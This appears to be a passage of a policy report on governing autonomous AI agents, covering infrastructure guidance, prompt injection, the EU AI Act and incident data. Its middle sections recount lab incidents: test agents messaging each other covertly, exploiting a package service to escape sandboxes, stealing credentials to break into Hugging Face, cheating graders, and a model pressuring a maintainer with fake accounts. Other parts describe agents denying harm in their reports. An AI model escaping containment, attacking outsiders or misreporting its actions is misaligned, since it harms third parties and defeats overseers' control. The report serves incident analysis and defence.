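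### How much control operators give AI now

Google DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes how Google gave an AI control of cooling equipment in its own data centres. At first the AI only recommended settings, which staff applied. Google later let it apply them itself. Every five minutes it read the sensors and chose settings that should save energy within safety limits, and the local control system checked them before carrying them out. Staff did not approve each change, but they could take back control at any time, which would return the cooling to its ordinary automatic rules.

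The system had a lot of autonomy over a narrow task, with the kind of fallback the waterworks would need. But it was a set of neural networks built for cooling, and the allied guidance is mainly about agents based on language models. The system's record is therefore better evidence for the controls around it than for letting a language model run pumps.

There is much less public detail about agents in power, water and transport. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things* describes uses in US infrastructure ranging from dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, groups of agents that support decisions. These agents leave the last step to a person, at least formally. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* finds limited information on where operators use AI or how much they depend on it. RAND Europe and the UK AI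 Security Institute are developing a way to monitor this. Without that information, nobody can tell how many operators follow the advice to start with low-risk tasks.

### Harnesses and hidden instructions

If the pump agent reads maintenance notes, anyone who can write a note can try to give it orders. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that this weakness differs from older ones that let attackers slip commands into data. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its privileges), but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

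Australia's agency has reached a similar conclusion. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announced its September 2026 guidance on how the harness affects an agent's security, governance and operational risk. The agency considers prompt injection impossible to fix and urges controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. The waterworks would therefore assume that a malicious note will eventually get through and ask what the agent could then do. If the controller refuses sudden changes and the harness accepts only schedules that keep the tank above 40%, an attacker could waste electricity but would struggle to cut off the town's water.

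These controls work better if the plant can tell its agents apart from its staff, as Amazon now can. Identity means which agent is making a request, and authorisation means what that agent is allowed to do. If the pump agent logs in as the shift engineer, the controller will accept any command the engineer could give.

In February 2026, the cyber security centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a concept paper on governing agents, including identity and authorisation standards, and promised further resources, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The concept paper is an early step, and an operator can't yet buy a controller that complies with it. David Soto, head of information security at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting" and that the government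 should explain how existing rules apply to agents.

### The European Union's binding rules

The EU's AI Act is law, and its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that serve as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A company that breaks the Act's rules on high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

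Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The rules don't require a person to approve every action, so the waterworks could comply with a daily schedule and a working fallback. But the requirement for a safe state means that somebody must work out how to stop the pumps safely, which the allied guidance leaves more open.

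It isn't certain that the Act would treat the pump agent as high-risk. The Act defines safety components to include any whose failure endangers people or property, which could easily cover an agent that controls water pressure. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it but aren't needed for it to function. It gives monitoring water pressure as an example. A company would have a financial reason to argue that its agent only saves electricity, but that argument would be weak if the agent could also burst a main.

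The Act, passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for this group of systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Operators should check the current timetable before relying on either date.

The allied agencies can update their advice much faster than the EU can amend a law, and their advice on credentials and permissions is more specific. But the advice is voluntary, so a water company that is short of money can ignore it. OpenMined reports that private companies make up 80% of the owners and operators of US critical infrastructure, so it is mostly private companies that decide whether to follow the advice there.

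### Is it cheaper to act now?

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December, argues that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it, and that delay will make mistakes difficult and prohibitively expensive to correct. It compares AI with the internet, noting that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. *Load-Bearing* also expects AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene.

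This could happen at the waterworks. In the agent's first month, the former pump operators still work there, and the company can switch the agent off and just use some extra electricity. Ten years later, those operators may have retired, and nobody may have practised running the pumps without the agent. RAND Europe lists this loss of skill among the risks, along with dependence on a few suppliers.

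However, delay matters more for some safeguards than for others. Giving each agent a separate login is fairly cheap at any time, but retraining control room staff is not. Acting early can also waste money if a plant installs expensive equipment to contain a kind of agent that soon disappears. The case for acting early is strongest for keeping manual skills and for anything the company builds into equipment that will last 20 years.

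Refusing automation carries risks too. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warns that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. It calls for AI-enabled defences in operational technology. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise argues that defenders will keep their advantage only if they adopt such tools at least as quickly as attackers do. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that operators should establish monitoring before they adopt AI. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company that could benefit from this advice, but operators do need to see what is happening on a plant's network to supervise an agent there.

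The need for better defences is a good reason to let an agent search a copy of the plant's network for weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to let one control the pumps, which requires different permissions and does nothing to stop an attacker. The case for a pump agent depends on how well the plant runs without one. If one tired person watches 40 alarms through the night, an agent might prevent shortages that this person would miss. The waterworks can count its missed alarms and overflows for a year before installing an agent, to provide a baseline for comparison.

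## AI labs' agents that acted on outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half of the cases reached an outside organisation. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many of the labs' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

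### Why a test can be dangerous

Engineers test software in staging because mistakes there do little harm as long as the test can't reach live systems. An AI lab's tests are riskier than most. To measure what a model can do, the lab switches off safeguards that customers' versions have. The model is often new, so nobody knows much about how it behaves. If the lab is measuring hacking ability, it has also told the agent to break into something. If that agent reaches the internet, it can attack outsiders who don't know about the test.

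A safety check before release comes too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages through a shared internal service that could reach the internet. They used the service to leave each other messages, then exploited flaws in it to get online.

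The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the exercises. They collected its users' login credentials from public web pages and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. PocketOS's agent similarly used a token it had found. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Much of this effort was pointless. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. Of the agents that recognised they were attacking a real company, some refused to take part and others carried on.

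### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It has found 19 instances in which Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

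### Bad behaviour or a badly built test

OpenAI blames both for the break-in. It identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Training had probably made the cheating worse. In one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the test's infrastructure became more common, and training then reinforced them.

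The test encouraged this behaviour. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had also given many jobs the same credential for the package service. It already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but had not turned it on for these tests.

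When OpenAI later gave the models the harness and written instructions that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI designed that experiment after the incident and calls it preliminary. Even so, an effect of that size suggests the setup mattered a great deal.

The UK institute's results show that the setup was not solely to blame. The most charitable explanation of what Mythos did is that it thought the software project was part of the test, so the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, according to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When the institute asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's own assessment calls the conduct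 "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't think they are being tested.

Other Anthropic incidents look much more like setup errors. TechRadar reports that the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacked what it believed was a practice target was therefore mostly doing its assigned task.

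METR and Redwood Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, also investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published an independent report on the same day as OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed. CyberScoop reports that critics want the labs to use established incident response firms instead of a few little-known research groups. OpenAI did have one such firm, CrowdStrike, check its findings, although it hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

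### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to the same kind of activity, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package service and taken it down, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They closed the known gaps and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

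OpenAI had alerts, and people investigated them. But the leaders handling the July outage did not realize that agents were coordinating with each other, even though colleagues had noticed this weeks before. OpenAI's public summary says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have". "Should have" is fairer, because by 5 July OpenAI knew that agents under test had taken over one of its internal systems.

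On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach there had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI finally exposed them.

Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI began halting the tests soon after the 19 July alert, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of models. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

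### What OpenAI changed

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

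In a second escape, in September, an OpenAI agent being trained in an environment meant to be offline reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. When it resumed, it cut off live internet access for all training of those models.

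OpenAI had good reason to ban all internet access during frontier model training. After July, it had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, but when it had its own agents attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. Agents in training now browse stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

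OpenAI has also built Control Room, a central system for stopping its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get Control Room's permission before it produces output. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop the job because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, all the models under its control stop until it is working again. A training run can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, but the same design would be dangerous for a waterworks. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system, which addresses the problem it had in late July.

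The 35-second halt is a small part of the response time, about 1% if staff need the full 30 minutes to receive an alert and another 30 to judge it. A monitoring model can avoid that wait by triggering a halt directly, provided that it detects the problem. According to The Insider, it detected the September escape.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight about this incident, and the staff who received the June alert let the agents continue.

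Under the remaining changes, every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case before it starts, a structured argument like those Waymo uses for its cars. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model to behave. As the model gains access to real work, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour. This is staged autonomy in which OpenAI regulates itself, since the bodies that may review these decisions are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

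### How long outsiders waited

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, a day after its own alert, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were behind the breach. It told the public on 21 July.

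Some other organisations seem to have waited much longer, although the published delays measure different things:

| Affected party | Delay | What the delay measures | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | First breach of its production systems to OpenAI's message | OpenAI |
| JFrog, which makes the package software | 10 days | Agents' first use of a flaw on 26 June to OpenAI's report of it | OpenAI |
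| Philadelphia police | 72 days | False tip from an Anthropic model to its discovery | TechRadar |
| Australia | 84 days | Breach to OpenAI's notice | TechRadar |
| Three companies | About four months | Breach by Google's Gemini to Google's confirmation | TechRadar |

The last three figures are secondhand, so they are less certain than the dates OpenAI published itself. The 72 days are how long the tip of 18 July went unnoticed, not how long Anthropic took to tell the police. If that figure is right, Anthropic could not have warned the police before about 28 September.

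An organisation that learns of a breach late may have already deleted the evidence. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, an organisation that learns of a breach on day 84 has six days to save its logs from the first day, and one that learns after four months has already lost them.

### The October practices

On 16 October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. An incident need not affect an outsider. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

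By these definitions, OpenAI had incidents well before July. On 8 May an agent tried to get online through the package service and failed, which was at least a near-miss. On 26 May agents succeeded, which was an incident even if they harmed nobody. If OpenAI had had a rule that classified both events this way, its responders might have taken the June alert more seriously.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies therefore treat an action caused by prompt injection (hidden instructions) as instructed. The Anthropic tests on machines wrongly connected to the internet are harder to classify, because the operator had asked for an attack, but on a different target.

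The practices cover five stages, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises:

- **Prepare.** Give agents only the access they need, assume that they will find any gap, rehearse the response, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk.
- **Detect.** Monitor the model, harness, computer and network, keep logs out of the agent's reach, and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary.
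- **Respond.** Save the evidence, shut down the agents involved automatically, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials they obtained.
- **Recover.** Rebuild from clean copies, then replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it.
- **Report.** Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, meet legal reporting duties, and share what happened with the government and the public.

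The replay is useful but could be falsely reassuring. If OpenAI had replayed June's activity on 7 July, it might have seen its repairs work, but the agents escaped through a different flaw the next day. Pausing similar agents until OpenAI understood the message board would have been more likely than the replay to prevent the break-in.

Careless training on an incident may reward the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it. The agencies therefore ask labs to design a recovery stage that does neither.

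The agencies also warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. According to CyberScoop, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that labs depend almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. People can still verify the key facts of a serious incident, as the agencies recommend, and decide when a run may restart.

### Whether the practices are too narrow

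The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". TechRadar objects that the organisations harmed by the agents were neither training nor testing agents. It also criticises the definition for leaving out attacks that use hidden instructions, and the monitoring advice for omitting the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act in a customer's systems.

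The complaint about hidden instructions is the weakest, since existing cyber security guidance already covers deliberate attacks. The complaint about accounts and tokens is stronger. A company that rents an agent usually can't see the model's reasoning, but it can see which account changed a record. TechRadar sensibly advises such companies to rely on logs from the system the agent acted on and to verify the agent's own report of its actions.

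There are good reasons for a narrow first document. Only a lab can pause a training run or preserve a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its main incident response guide and may add a part on misuse and malfunction. Companies that use agents already have the allied agencies' April guide. The National Law Review overlooks that guide when it calls the October document the first government effort of its kind.

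The practices' narrow scope is harder to defend in the reporting stage, which is meant to help outsiders. Under the practices, a lab should contact the organisations its agents have harmed, but those organisations also need to know what to ask for. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call and what they owe their own customers.

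Firm deadlines would also help. The practices ask labs to inform the public as early as feasible, while a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted stronger contract terms on notification. Such terms would protect a lab's customers, but an organisation that has no contract with the lab would need a legal right to prompt notice.

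## What the cases share and where they differ

An acne prescription and a deleted database have little in common technically, but anyone governing the agent behind either one has to answer the same questions. The table gives the answers for all eight cases. For banks and critical infrastructure, it describes possible harm because those cases concern guidance rather than accidents.

| Case | What the agent could do | Can the harm be undone? | How fast it spreads | Who bears it | Who can stop the agent | Evidence required before it gained freedom |
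|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Anything its tools and a found token allowed, including deleting live data | Yes, after two days | Seconds | PocketOS, rental firms and their customers | PocketOS, but not in time | None known |
| Amazon | Change live systems with an engineer's access, according to press reports | Yes, by rebuilding | Unclear, but the outage reportedly lasted 13 hours | Amazon and its customers | Engineers | None known |
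| Claude Code | Run commands and edit files with the user's access | Usually for files, rarely for payments or messages | Seconds | Mostly the user or employer | The user, a second model and fixed rules | Anthropic's own tests |
| Utah prescriptions | Renew listed drugs or prescribe acne creams | Not always | Days to months | Patients | Physicians, pharmacists and the state | A set number of reviewed cases and the state's approval |
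| Waymo | Drive on approved roads | Not injuries or deaths | Seconds, with the same fault in every car | Passengers and other road users | Waymo and regulators | State permits and Waymo's own safety case |
| Banks | Make payments and route credit decisions | Sometimes | Seconds to minutes | Banks and their customers | Bank staff and automatic limits | Whatever the bank decides |
| Critical infrastructure | Anything from giving advice to running equipment | Not if equipment breaks | Seconds to hours | The public | Operators and ordinary controllers | A good record, with no set threshold, under voluntary guidance |
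| AI labs' tests | Run commands in a sandbox, then reach the internet through flaws | Partly | Days | Outside organisations | The lab | None from outside, though OpenAI now requires an internal safety case |

### Did permissions matter more than skill?

The damage to software in these cases mostly depended on what the agent could access. But each incident happened once, with one model, so the cases alone can't show what a better model would have done. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran five current models in them. Almost every rebuild had a control version that removed only the hazard blamed in the report. For the Replit deletion, the hazard was software tests that used the live database, so the control had them use a temporary one.

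The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained 2%.

The 2% understates how much skill matters, because all five models were fairly recent. Wang and colleagues also tried older or weaker models on the 51 rebuilds in which none of the five had caused harm, and these models caused harm in 23 of those rebuilds. The 75% covers permissions, but also the task and everything else about the situation.

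Whether an agent causes harm also depends on what it knows about its situation. Wang and colleagues ran one experiment on incidents that the models usually repeated. After each tool output, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. Repeating an existing rule in the user's message helped much less, and the models' harm rates were still 67% to 80%. However, someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it.

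*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses by giving agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords, and counting the runs in which an agent went beyond the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in more permissive harnesses. But changing the model within one harness also changed the rate, by as much as 15.9 percentage points.

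Waymo does not fit the pattern well. Any taxi that can change lanes can also enter a closed lane, so its safety depends mainly on how well the software drives. Regulators can ban it from freeways, but that also prevents safe trips. In Utah, the list of permitted drugs limits the harm the AI can cause, but a patient taking a permitted blood thinner still depends on the AI to ask the right questions.

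OpenAI's agents are an exception for another reason. They had no permission to use the internet but were skilled enough to reach it by exploiting flaws. Permissions limit an agent only if it can't get around them, and more capable agents are better at doing so.

### Did approval weaken as volume grew?

Only the Claude Code case includes measurements of this, and its testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The evidence from Amazon is one executive's description. The Utah case doesn't fit the pattern well so far, because its physicians disagreed with 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and there is no published evidence that their attention fell. They have also reviewed far fewer renewals than the number of commands a busy programmer approves.

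People can also fail when there is little to review. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June alert, although colleagues had seen similar activity weeks earlier. Waymo's remote staff had too many requests during San Francisco's power cut, but the problem was the queue rather than boredom. A company that blames approval fatigue for every bad decision may send reviewers fewer requests when it needs to give them better information or hire more reviewers.

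Even a reviewer who never tires can reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes. Wang and colleagues simulated a user who approved only the actions that the task required. With this check, the five models caused no harm in 135 sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 40% without the check.

### Did controls come only after failures?

Railway, Amazon and OpenAI all added controls after something had gone wrong. This pattern partly reflects which cases get reported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports, notes that controls that hold are seldom reported. If a token with narrow permissions had stopped PocketOS's agent, the case would not have been reported.

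Some controls were not prompted by a major failure. Utah is the clearest example, because it set its review stages before the AI renewed any prescriptions. Waymo needed permits before it could carry passengers, but it tightened its freeway limits only after its cars had entered closures. Anthropic changed Claude Code's approval system because users weren't reading the requests. The allied agencies' advice on infrastructure was also mostly preventive.

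In several of the failures, a suitable control already existed but did not cover what the software was doing. Railway delayed deletions made through its website, and OpenAI had monitoring software that it had not turned on for the tests. Amazon's engineers reportedly needed approval for changes that Kiro could make without it. Knight Capital had set a limit that nothing enforced. A company could therefore find some of these gaps before an accident by listing the checks that apply to its staff and testing whether its agents can avoid them.

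### Why cars and prescriptions met a gatekeeper

Waymo's taxis and Utah's prescribing AI needed state permission before release, while the software agents mostly faced only rules set by their owners or suppliers.

The stakes don't explain well which cases need outside approval. A cream for mild acne needed the state's agreement, but OpenAI's hacking tests needed no outside approval, and an agent that pays out a bank's money may not need any either.

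Older law better explains the differences. States already licensed drivers and prescribers, so an AI built to do either job was subject to rules written for people. Database administrators generally don't need a licence, so an agent doing their work faced no such rule. Banks are heavily regulated, but regulators license the bank and let it choose most of its software.

Lawmakers have felt little pressure to add a gatekeeper partly because software changes are easy to undo. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent's work. In about 90.5% of them, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in another 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. Requiring a permit for every coding agent would mostly delay work in which developers can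 fix the mistakes themselves.

That argument doesn't apply to an agent that can delete production data, send payments or attack another company. Five of the 11 serious episodes affected something outside the developer's own project and computer. Older law is probably the main reason for the difference, and it leaves a gap where agents do dangerous work that never required a licence. The EU's AI Act would close part of this gap because it regulates systems by their use.

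### What 188 cases and 65% can show

Eight cases are too few to show what usually happens, so larger collections are useful. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 188 cases in which AI systems harmed organisations without an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 relevant cases, including the 188.

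The published categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases. Their sum, 218, matches neither total, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain why. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had recovered it a month before they published. Such errors are common in collections built from news reports. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually to fix a number, date or model name.

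Halamish and Tokarev published the study for Cyera, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject. Two months later, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) used the Hugging Face break-in to help promote a new product, Agent Guardian.

We also can't tell from the 188 cases whether agents are becoming more dangerous. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise that they link to the spread of coding agents. If cases grew fivefold while agents took ten times as many actions, for example, each action would be half as likely as before to lead to a reported case.

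The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 65% of surveyed organisations had at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The figure comes from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to the alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The alliance is a non-profit, but Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

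Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found that a much lower share, 47% of 445 respondents, had experienced a security incident involving an agent. That survey ran in September and November 2025, and its sponsor, Zenity, also sells agent security. Sampling error of about five percentage points in either figure is too small to explain the 18-point gap. Incidents may have become more common by January, or the surveys may have asked different questions or reached different people. Token Security describes its 65% as covering "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include ordinary automation.

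The figure has also lost detail as others have repeated it. IT Brew doesn't mention the sponsor and implies that the incidents led to all three harms: data exposure, disruption and financial losses. In the survey, only 35% reported financial losses.

The percentage of organisations that had an incident is a poor measure of the risk from each agent, because it does not account for how many agents each organisation runs. Suppose incidents happen independently and at the same average rate in every organisation. If 35% had none in a year, the average is about 1.05 incidents per organisation, because e^−1.05 is about 0.35. That is roughly one incident a year for every ten agents if each organisation has ten, but one for every thousand if each has 1,000.

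In the survey, 38% of organisations say they require a person's approval when an agent exceeds its scope, but only 11% say they block the action automatically.

### Better public sources

Kumar and colleagues' registry is easier to check than Cyera's count, although their employer also sells agent security. Each of its 487 records includes a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person reviewed them all. The registry separates real harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. It lists 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Harmless mistakes rarely become public, so these figures don't show that 95% of agents' mistakes do harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts as failure rates, and cite NASA's voluntary aviation reports, which have the same limitation. The registry also doesn't record any agent's access to tools, so it can't be used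 to test whether permissions matter more than skill.

The collections suggest that ordinary mistakes deserve as much attention as attacks. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents that did real-world harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines 547 confirmed failures from public GitHub issue reports and finds that the most consequential failures happened during ordinary tasks.

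Of these sources, Tang and colleagues have the best public data for estimating how often hard-to-reverse episodes happen, because their 20,574 coding sessions include those where nothing went wrong. There were eleven such episodes, or about one per 1,900 sessions. Allowing for chance, the rate could be between one per 1,000 and one per 3,700. At one per 1,900, a company running 100 sessions a day would have one such episode about every 19 days.

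The estimate is still rough. The study covers only developers who chose to make their logs public, and it misses any damage they didn't mention to the agent. A language model rated how serious each episode was, and its ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. Because there were only 11 serious episodes, a few wrong ratings would change the rate considerably.

### What an incident report should include

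*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that an incident report identify the exact model and system version, the agent's tools and what those tools allowed it to do. Developers should also keep complete logs of prompts, tool outputs and the model's reasoning. Because the logs can contain private information, the public report could include an edited version while investigators see the full logs.

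Wang and colleagues never reproduced the harm in 12 of their 108 rebuilds, including a version of Amazon's Kiro deletion. Most of the reports behind these 12 left out what had led the agent to the harmful step, and without such details other people can't test an explanation of the harm. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

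Reports should cover near-misses too, because a blocked deletion can reveal the same weakness as a successful one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) finds no widely used system for collecting near-misses involving AI. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but defines these incidents mainly by harm that has already happened. California's law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody has been hurt.

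To calculate a failure rate, organisations would also have to publish how many agents they ran and how many irreversible actions those agents took, including in months without an incident. Hosting companies may be best placed to supply these numbers for deletions like the one at PocketOS. If Railway can tell agents' requests from people's, it could count how many storage volumes its customers' agents delete and how many of those deletions customers cancel within 48 hours.

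## Why engineering practice came before theory

Utah requires physicians to review 250 prescriptions in each drug group before Doctronic's AI gets more freedom, and Railway holds deletions for 48 hours. Neither Utah nor Railway has published a calculation behind its number, and probably none exists. The organisations in the eight cases mostly chose their controls by judgement and trial, as Anthropic did when it tested versions of Claude Code's automatic check.

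An engineer designing a bridge can calculate which beam would fail first, what load it can bear and how much margin to add. Similarly, a theory of agent governance would let engineers predict how an agent will fail in a setting where nobody has used it, guarantee that a limit holds whatever the agent does, and work out how much oversight is enough for a given risk.

### Theories that already existed

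Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that mature theory was available, but companies instead stretched methods for ordinary automation to cover agents. In their view, control theory suits a single agent, the study of complex systems suits groups of agents, cybernetics suits the people supervising them, and reliability engineering suits large fleets. Older theories explain much of what went wrong in the eight cases but are less useful for calculation.

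Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system will eventually have a serious accident, however carefully people run it, if it has both tight coupling and complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. PocketOS fits this description well because nobody there knew that its token could delete storage, and the deletion took effect immediately. Railway's 48-hour delay is the kind of slack that Perrow recommended. But Railway can't use his account to work out whether four hours would have been enough, or how many deletions to expect in a year.

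Nancy Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) write in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that "safety is a control problem, not merely a component property". In Leveson's account, whoever or whatever controls a process has a model of it and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Analysts using her method ask of each command what happens if it is missing, dangerous in the circumstances, badly timed, or too short or too long.

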